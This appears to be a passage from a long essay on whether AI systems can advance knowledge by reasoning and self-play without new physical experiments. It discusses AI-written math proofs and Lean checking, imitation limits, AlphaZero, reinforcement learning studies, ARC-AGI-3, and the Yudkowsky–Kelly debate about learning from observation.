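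OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9 per cent of them. That is not quite a success rate, because the company published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It did not publish the failures, which would show what kinds of problem the model cannot solve.

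A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but some to contain serious errors, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. He is concerned about the majority that have no Lean proof, since only about 42 per cent of the main results came with one.

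Unchecked results are riskier when they build on one another. One manuscript claims that no procedure can decide which equations built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication have solutions in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 90 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct would be about 73 per cent. Writing the proofs in Lean removes most of this risk, because Lean checks every step, including those taken from other results.

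Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what readers think it means. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The risk of a mismatch is small for some results, such as a manuscript on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the function's important zeros lie on the centre line of a certain strip. The manuscript rules out zeros in the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. Earlier mathematicians had ruled them out only in a narrowing sliver. The manuscript's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the function, so a mistake in the wording is unlikely.

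Two other OpenAI results show that the worry is sometimes justified. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe moving fluids. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, in which case the model may have produced two different proofs. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes. If so, the proof would not solve the prize problem even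 if it contains no errors.

People have been slower to understand the new proofs than to check them with software. The manuscripts include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that this proof had passed Lean's checks but that people had understood hardly any of the new proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, an expert on the conjecture, who found the text full of references to earlier work with no explanation of why it applied.

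Seven weeks later, the situation was much the same for a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the prize problems. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said the result simplified his own work but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a *Financial Times* report.

On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that colleagues soon reduced the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran several independent checkers on it and found no errors. Sutherland's checks also supported the proof. Rubinstein has begun a written explanation with the help of three AI systems, but at 265 pages it is still incomplete. The prize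 committee has not accepted the proof, and its rules require more than a successful computer check. A result this important deserves caution for some months yet, though a proof that passes several independent checkers is much harder to doubt than an unchecked manuscript.

### New ideas and new arrangements of old ones

Some mathematicians accept these results but regard them as clever arrangements of human work. Their best examples come from ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. One showed that a kind of mathematical object exists that many had hoped did not. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019, much as Swanson combined papers on blood. Another improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in spaces with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, complained that its central argument came from one of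 his papers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London likewise called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built.

The strongest counterexample may be a result on the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 OpenAI published arrangements, found by one of its models, in which the number grows at least as fast as n¹⁺ᵟ for some fixed δ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

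The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's best journals without hesitation. Yet Bubeck, who had good reason to praise it, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thinks people had made little progress partly because they believed the conjecture was true, so few of them looked for a counterexample. If she is right, the model succeeded partly because it did not act on a mistaken belief that mathematicians had passed on to one another.

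It is hard to say exactly what counts as fundamentally new. In one sense every proof is a rearrangement, since Lean builds all of them from the same few axioms and rules. If a new idea had to owe nothing to earlier work, hardly any human proof would qualify either. Adamczewski and Bloom, who have studied the five Erdős solutions most closely, think experts need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. They note that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem.

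Problem 548 shows why the ingredients of a proof are a poor guide to its originality. Suppose a network has n points and m links. A tree is a connected pattern with no loops, and the conjecture is that a network with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points. The proof considers every order in which you could list the n points, and counts how often the first point in the list is linked to a later one. Either end of a link can come first, and the other points can then follow in (n − 1)! orders, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!. A second argument shows that, if some tree is missing from the network, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Therefore

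2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than that must contain the tree.

Undergraduates learn to count the same thing in two ways, but the conjecture had been open since 1962 and nobody had found the right thing to count. A proof that only combined three known theorems could also be extremely hard to find, because there are about 170 trillion ways to choose three theorems from 100,000.

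One way to make the distinction more precise is to measure how much a proof adds to existing knowledge. A proof that takes only a few lines given the existing literature would count as a small addition, and one that needs hundreds of new definitions would count as a large one. This resembles measures of information based on program length and has similar weaknesses: the result depends on what the literature already contains, and a long, clumsy proof would score higher than a short, elegant one. On this measure, the solution to problem 548 would look trivial.

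It might be more useful to judge a result by how much easier it makes proving other things. That takes time to find out, but it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of originality. The unit distance proof does well so far. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another old Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. The zeta function result already supports four other manuscripts in the October release, although the same model wrote those too.

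Premise 4 does not depend on which description is right, because either way the systems reached conclusions that nobody had known, without new observations of the physical world. The distinction matters more for how long such progress can last. If models can only rearrange what people have written, they might use up the most valuable arrangements and then slow down. But every new theorem adds to the stock of ideas to combine, as in Weitzman's model, and Lean can quickly reject false proofs, so mathematics could keep growing for a long time without new measurements.

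Lean does not show which theorems are worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures how well a system solves problems, not how well it finds them, and that in much of mathematics finding the right question is the harder part. People chose the questions in their test, but it is less certain that people chose those in the October release. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which are very specialised or go against what experts believed. These mathematicians suspect that the model chose those questions itself, but OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked.

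## Learning by imitation and learning by trial and error

The models behind the new proofs began by learning to predict what people had written. A common argument is that this should have kept them at the writers' level, a supposed limit called the imitation ceiling. On this view, a perfect predictor would write just as people do, mistakes included, and further training would have nothing left to improve.

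Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a simple version of it. Suppose k experts answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns to give each answer exactly as often as they do. The model's average score is then the average of theirs:

model's score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

An average can't exceed its largest member. If three teachers get 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the questions right, a model that imitates them perfectly gets 70 per cent. But the proof applies only to a model that already matches its teachers. It doesn't show how much ability the model needs to predict them that well, or what happens if it stops copying them exactly.

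### Predicting a text and writing it

Text can be much easier to write than to predict. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone who has chosen 83 and 97 can easily write "8,051, 83, 97", but a model that has seen only 8,051 has to factor it to predict the rest. Chemists can run a reaction and write down what happened, but a model predicting their results section has to infer the outcome. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the model becomes as capable as the writers.

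Some readers objected that you can't infer much about what a model will achieve from its training goal. A model that can't factor large numbers, for example, will spread its guesses over many primes and improve on easier text instead. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* rejected the post's claim that the model's task is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also make predictions, such as what the eyes will see next, and that there is no limit to how difficult this can be. Yudkowsky replied that he was only rebutting the idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the text. That narrower point seems right, but it doesn't show how far above human level a real model will get. Nor does it show how a model could learn unobserved facts, however strongly training rewards the right answer.

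A good predictor may also be more capable than its output shows. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows you well enough to foresee your mistakes. She makes them when she plays you, though she would not otherwise. Similarly, a model that continues a weak player's chess game may play a blunder it could have avoided.

### Averaging away mistakes

Lowering a model's temperature makes it imitate people less faithfully. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours its most likely outputs. At temperature 1, it chooses each output as often as it predicts a person would. At 0.5, it squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which favours the common choices. Near zero, it almost always makes the most common choice.

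Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in a certain position. The table shows how often the model finds it, depending on what the other 60 per cent do.

| Temperature | Mistakes spread evenly over six moves | All mistaken players choose the same move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| Near 0 | Almost always | Almost never |

Lowering the temperature is therefore like holding a vote. It removes mistakes that few people share and reinforces those that most people make.

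Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from the chess website Lichess, which holds about a billion games from January to October 2023. They trained one model on games between players rated no higher than 1,000, another on players up to 1,300 and a third on players up to 1,500. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the rules or a picture of the board. Each model played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1,500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

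Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because the third model's data was less diverse. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, moves varied less among players in the 1,500 group than among those in the weaker groups. A player rated 1,000 may know roughly what a 1,500 player knows but blunder more, in ways that differ from person to person. A 1,500 player seems to lack ideas that a 2,000 player has, and a vote among 1,500 players can't supply ideas that hardly any of them have.

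The improvement also came mainly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. That fits the idea that the model was avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A rating of 1,500 is roughly average for the site, so these models improved from weak to ordinary play.

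### Knowing what many people know

A model can surpass each of its teachers just by learning from all of them, without correcting any of their mistakes. A chatbot can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, which few people can do. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this by training a small language model on text written by simulated experts, who each knew some of a large set of facts. The facts were about fictional people and places, so the model could not have seen them before.

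When each expert specialised, the model could answer almost every question, even if no expert knew more than 1 per cent of the facts. This required enough experts, and they had to write mostly about what they knew. For two experts, a and b, the condition is

average of (score of a − score of b) × (share written by a − share written by b) > 0

where the average is over all the questions. In other words, the better-informed expert on a subject generally has to write more about it. The internet probably meets this condition for contract law, since lawyers write most of the detailed texts, but less reliably for diets.

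The harder test was to combine facts that no single expert knew. Suppose one expert knows who captains a ship and another knows where that captain was born. The model has to give the captain's birthplace when asked only about the ship. It answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple method based on which words often occur together. When it could write down the intermediate step, such as the captain's name, its score rose above 60 per cent. Imitation can therefore give a model some ability to combine knowledge from different experts, though the model in this experiment often failed to connect two facts that it had learned separately.

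Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills. A model that has only learned to imitate may produce an idea nobody has had, but it cannot use imitation to find out whether the idea works.

### The era of experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) base their case for trial and error mainly on that gap. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is the reinforcement learning pioneer who disputed the cultural account with Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that the supply of human data good enough to improve strong systems is running out, and that such data can't contain discoveries nobody has made. They propose four changes.

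| | Systems that learn from human data | Systems that learn from experience |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Short conversations, with little carried over | One stream of experience lasting months or years |
| Actions and observations | Text from and to a user | Software, sensors and instruments, such as a telescope |
| Rewards | A person's opinion of an answer | Measured results, such as a resting heart rate |
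| Reasoning | Steps that imitate human thought | Predictions of what the system's own actions will cause, perhaps in a non-human form |

The change to rewards matters most for the imitation ceiling. If a cook scores a cake recipe by reading it, a system trained on her scores can't learn that a strange combination tastes good when she expects it to taste bad. If she bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the system can learn something she didn't know, because her feedback now depends on the result.

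Silver and Sutton use the history of physics to show why this matters. A system trained on human reasoning might have explained a physical event by spirits 5,000 years ago and by God 1,000 years ago. It would have used Newton's mechanics 300 years ago and quantum mechanics 50 years ago. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without a similar connection to the world, they write, even a sophisticated agent would become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

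The example is persuasive about testing ideas but overstates how much each advance depended on new observations. Johannes Kepler spent years studying measurements that Tycho Brahe had already made, and found from them that Mars moves in an ellipse. Someone trained on the astronomy of 1600 could in principle have used existing data to move beyond its assumptions. "Echo chamber" is also a poor description of a system that can connect papers from different fields, as Google's AI co-scientist did when it proposed how pieces of bacterial DNA spread.

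Learning from consequences has its own dangers. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blogger's response to the paper, warns that misleading feedback may push a learner further off course. A cook who cuts short the preparation of bitter manioc, for example, sees no harm for a long time. A health assistant that learned from weekly measurements could go wrong in the same way. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could correct a badly chosen reward, but in this case the users would not notice the problem either.

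They also accept that physical experience takes time. They write that even if AI designs a drug, real-world trials can't finish overnight, and that this may naturally slow AI's self-improvement. Premise 5 is much the same claim about the physical world.

Silver has since founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the idea. According to Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, it is building a "superlearner" that will discover everything from its own experience, with no pretraining. Huang and Lin work for Sequoia, which is investing in the company, so their enthusiasm is not independent evidence. The plan goes further than the 2025 paper's hope of combining the breadth of systems trained on human data with the ability to discover things. Sutton has co-founded a company, Oak Lab. According to Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, its founders believe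 the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a system has to keep learning after its release.

### Games against itself

The clearest successes of learning without imitation come from board games. The original AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from about 160,000 human games and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues described in 2017 and 2018, started with only the rules and random moves.

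| Program | Games against itself | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 4.9 million | Beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 29 million | Beat AlphaGo Master, a stronger version, by 89 games to 11 |
| AlphaZero at chess, after 9 hours | 44 million | Won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839 against Stockfish |

Silver's team also compared imitation and self-play directly by training a second network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. This network remained better than AlphaGo Zero at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero discovered many standard human sequences for playing in the corners, and later replaced some of them with others. It was slow to learn ladders, which are chains of forced captures that people teach to beginners.

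Self-play leaves gaps in what a program learns, because the program meets only the situations that its own play produces. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that had also learned by self-play. The opponent was too weak to beat human amateurs, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by getting the program to misjudge large encircled groups of stones, a mistake no ordinary human player would have made. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat a similar program in 14 games out of 15.

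### Proofs and programs

In mathematics, a proof checker can determine whether an attempt succeeds, as the rules do in a game. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, was first trained on about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated 100 million more by working with a formal checker. Starting from the human proofs allowed some of its attempts to succeed, and training on those successes made similar steps more likely. People also supplied much of its practice material, since another network produced the formal problems by translating about a million that people had written in ordinary language.

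AlphaProof and a geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42 at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved a problem that only five human contestants solved. However, it took up to three days on a single problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, combines imitation with trial and error differently. A Gemini language model suggests changes to a program, an automated procedure runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Hunters improved the kayak keel in a similar way, but AlphaEvolve can test thousands of versions on a computer. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method that had been the best of its kind. On more than 50 open mathematical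 problems, it matched the best known answer about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

Another of AlphaEvolve's programs schedules work in Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve tested candidates in a simulation based on past workloads, and Google then measured the best one in its real data centres, where it recovered about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. Anyone can verify a faster multiplication method with algebra, but the scheduling program had to be tested in use because the simulation might have left out something that matters in a real data centre.

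If experience means observations of the physical world, premise 5 is false, because AlphaZero and AlphaProof improved greatly without any. If it includes responses from a simulator or a proof checker, the premise could still be true, but the need for experience would hardly limit the speed of progress, since systems can gain it quickly. For example, AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second.

Everything AlphaGo Zero learned about good play could be derived from the rules of Go, whereas facts about soil often have to be observed. With a thousand fields and one harvest a year, a system that needed 4.9 million trials to learn how to fertilise wheat would take 4,900 years.

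### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability to language models

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves language models' scores. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether the models learn new methods for solving problems or just become more likely to use methods they already had.

They measured pass@k, the proportion of problems that a model solves at least once when it gets k attempts at each. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

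Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Afterwards, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves the second, because training has made it stop using the unusual approach that the second problem needs.

| Attempts per problem | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
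|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning is far better with a single attempt, but the original can solve more problems if it has enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with several families of models. On one set of mathematical problems, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before reinforcement learning than after it, when given 128 attempts at each.

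Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. In programming, a wrong program rarely passes every test. In mathematics, the researchers read the original model's working on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in one set of school-level questions. For 24 of them, at least one attempt used correct reasoning.

In these experiments, a smaller model that learned by imitating a stronger model's written solutions could solve problems it couldn't solve before, while trial and error mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do. This fits the cultural account well.

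Yet producing an answer occasionally is very different from knowing it. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that surprised professional commentators. Its network for predicting human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000. By the standard of pass@k, a player who imitated humans could find that move, since it would probably turn up in a few tens of thousands of attempts. But the imitator would have had no reason to prefer it to terrible moves that were equally rare. Even a program that plays at random has some chance of playing a perfect game of Go, so by this standard, no training would add anything if attempts were unlimited.

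The difference grows when a task has several steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the chance for each step to 90 per cent, the model will succeed about 35 per cent of the time. The original model could find every step, but in practice it could not complete the proof. Yue and colleagues avoided extreme cases by allowing no more than about 1,024 attempts, and their conclusion applies to the training methods of the time. They suggest that longer training and more interaction with an environment might do better.

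Some later work supports that suggestion. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and reported in 2025 that it solved some logic puzzles that the original model never solved in any of its attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a mathematical answer as correct only if another model rated its reasoning as sound. By that measure, the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of the original on competition problems, even when both had many attempts. This result conflicts with the hand checks by Yue's team, and automatic ratings can be wrong, so it remains uncertain how much guessing matters.

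Lifan Yuan and colleagues ran a cleaner test with invented operations on strings of letters. They first taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two. The model could then solve some problems that combined more than two. Imitating correct solutions to the same training problems worked much less well. Since the operations were made up, the model could not have seen these combinations in its original training data. It learned a way to combine skills it already had, and a good deal of human invention works the same way.

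*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue's team, that reinforcement learning can increase a model's reasoning capacity if the training problems are arranged in a suitable order. Order might matter because when every attempt at a problem fails, every attempt gets the same score, and the model learns nothing about which one came closest. Training on easier problems first can raise its chance of solving the hard one until some attempts succeed.

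The experiments mostly use small models that anyone can download. Outsiders can't easily repeat them on the systems that settled open Erdős problems, because companies seldom release the version of a model from before reinforcement learning. The evidence supports the view that ordinary reinforcement learning in early 2025 mainly sharpened abilities the models already had, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't add new ones.

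### Learning an unfamiliar game

AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games, whereas a person can pick up the idea of a new video game in a few minutes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of this quicker learning. The test is from the foundation that maintains a series created by François Chollet, who argued that most human intelligence lies outside the individual brain. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by acting, and later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, with 183 levels, and 110 other games that the foundation keeps back for evaluations and competitions.

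The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

(actions in the human baseline ÷ actions the AI took)²

up to a maximum of 115 per cent, and later levels count for more. An AI that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 gets 25 per cent for that level, and one that takes 200 gets 1 per cent. A very low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system solved almost nothing. One that completed every level with 14 times as many actions as people would score about half a per cent.

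That was roughly the best score of any leading model when the test came out in March 2026. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model keeps available during a long task. The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies and does not claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence.

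The gap between the two scores suggests that Astra could work out the games but, under the standard set-up, had trouble fully using what it had already seen. Remembering what it has seen is part of learning from experience, so it is reasonable to credit the whole system with the higher score. The lower score is better evidence of how Astra compares with other models.

Part of the difficulty for earlier models may have been seeing the grid rather than learning the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five text games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. Some of the original puzzles depend on spatial layout, so the text versions were not exact copies and the result is only a rough indication.

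Learning a game in a few dozen actions matters more for premise 5 than learning one in a few million, because slow physical experience would limit a system less if it could learn a lot from each observation. Astra had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it played, and probably learned from it what keys, doors and goals usually look like. Its success is therefore better evidence for combining imitation with experience than for starting without human data. The games are also easier to learn from than most experiments, since people designed them to be solvable and each action has an immediate result.

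### What people have learned from the machines

People can add what a program discovers by trial and error to their own culture if they can learn it. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero and four chess grandmasters. The researchers searched the program's internal activity for patterns that influenced its choice of moves, and kept those that were rare in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. They then chose positions that illustrated each pattern. The grandmasters tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit was, and some of it may have come from practising similar positions. Still, these were among the best players in the world, and they apparently learned something from examples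 without a verbal explanation.

The evidence from Go covers far more people. Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions had changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also made more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier new moves. For example, professionals had long regarded an early invasion of the corner as a beginner's mistake, but it became common after AlphaGo used it successfully.

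Watching AlphaGo's games may not have been enough to improve professional play. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues studied professional games from 2015 to 2019 and found that play improved after October 2017, when a strong Go program, Leela Zero, became freely available. Players could now try a move of their own and immediately see the program's reply and how much the move changed their chance of winning. The improvement was greatest in the early part of the game and among younger players. The program's output did not include the reasons a move was good, so a professional could adopt the move, win with it and teach it to her students without any of them knowing why it worked.

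## How far reasoning can replace physical experiment

A program can evaluate a Go move in seconds, but a doctor who wants to know whether a drug works has to give it to patients and wait. Premise 5, the need for new experience, is strongest for physical facts that nobody has observed, because no computation on existing records can settle them. The premise leaves open how many such facts a discovery needs and how long they take to collect. It would barely limit a reasoner who needed one observation where people need a thousand.

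### Two essays from 2008

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a story set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. People read the changes as binary digits and collect 4,194,304 of them in a month and a half. Over the next ten years they come to suspect the digits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. A second picture arrives, then a third ten years after that, and physicists work out how the objects move. The senders turn out to be aliens who think extremely slowly and are trying to teach humanity the word for "rock". By then people understand much of the aliens' physics, and they eventually trick someone in the aliens' world into mixing the ingredients for tiny machines.

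Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame.

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, took nearly the opposite view in the same year. His essay *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, is named for the belief that enough thinking can solve a problem by itself. Kelly imagines an AI smarter than any person appearing one day in 2045, and expects little to happen the next day. He argues that no mind could discover how cells age by reading all the existing literature, because too many of the necessary experiments haven't been done. Experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists who became a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new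 about particles without a collider. Kelly expects computer models of cells to run very fast, but someone would have to check them against real cells, which can't be sped up.

The essays agree more than they seem to. In the story, physicists have to revise their theory heavily after the third picture, and people read the aliens' physics papers and use the aliens' laboratories before they build anything. They learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens did, but they still need the experiments. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science. The essays disagree mostly about how much a very capable mind could learn from each observation.

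### What a falling apple can show

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal took the claim about the apple literally. A few frames might be enough to show that the apple is a solid object and that it accelerates steadily. Later frames add less because they mostly repeat what the earlier ones showed. A better camera wouldn't necessarily help either, because more pixels don't always add information.

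The video would not show that masses attract each other. Two apples dropped side by side fall straight down without visibly approaching each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (The blog post gives a distance roughly ten times smaller, apparently through a slip in dividing by the mass.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple pulls it. To measure this kind of attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. A mind that saw only the video could explain the fall by a huge attracting mass somewhere below the picture, or equally well by the camera being in an accelerating spaceship.

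Some readers replied that a superintelligence might approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data, rather than work as a human physicist does. Each extra bit in a program's length halves its starting weight, and the method discards programs that contradict the data. General relativity might fit into a program of less than a kilobyte, while a few images contain megabytes, so there seems to be plenty of data to identify it.

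That would work only if the data could distinguish between the theories. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict falls too similar for a webcam to detect the difference, so both would survive, and Newton's would presumably stay ahead because it takes a shorter program. The search is also too large for any computer to carry out. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸, possible one-kilobyte programs, whereas the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations in its history. A real reasoner therefore has to guess which few ideas are worth considering.

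Yudkowsky's claim was weaker than the one titotal set out to refute. He said general relativity would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. That may be true, since mathematicians had developed the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it. But an engineer can't build anything on a hypothesis that is one of many, and ranking it above the others would take observations of planets or starlight.

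Even the correct theory may not be enough to predict what a system will do. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that the motion of the inner planets is chaotic. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position would make it impossible to predict where the Earth will be in its orbit in a little over 100 million years. Small errors in the starting values also grew in Lorenz's weather simulation until its forecasts were useless.

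Still, Yudkowsky is right that people often leave information unused for a long time. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, sketches how Galileo could have reached the law of gravity with the knowledge and skills he had. Newton published the law 76 years later, in 1687. Such a route is much easier to find in hindsight, but the sketch suggests that for some of those years physicists were held back more by a missing idea than by missing data.

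### Two theories that ran ahead of the evidence

General relativity is one of the best examples of what reasoning can do. Mercury's oval orbit slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun shifts a little each century. The pull of the other planets explains most of the shift. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier calculated that 38 arcseconds a century remained unexplained, and Simon Newcomb later raised the figure to 43. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the discrepancy takes more than 8,000 years to reach one degree.

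Astronomers had several explanations for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan. This was reasonable, because in 1846 he had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where Neptune would be. Others suggested a cloud of dust near the Sun or a tiny change to Newton's law. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity gives the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century without any adjustment. He had reached the theory largely by thinking about why all objects fall at the same rate, and the figure that supported it had been published decades earlier.

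Einstein's reasoning had also produced a wrong prediction. In 1911, before he had finished the theory, he predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. German astronomers travelled to Crimea to test this during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War began and Russia detained them. The finished theory roughly doubled the prediction, to about 1.75 arcseconds. At the eclipse of 1919, British teams measured about 1.98 arcseconds in Brazil and 1.61 on the island of Príncipe. The uncertainties were large, but the results fit the new figure far better than the old one.

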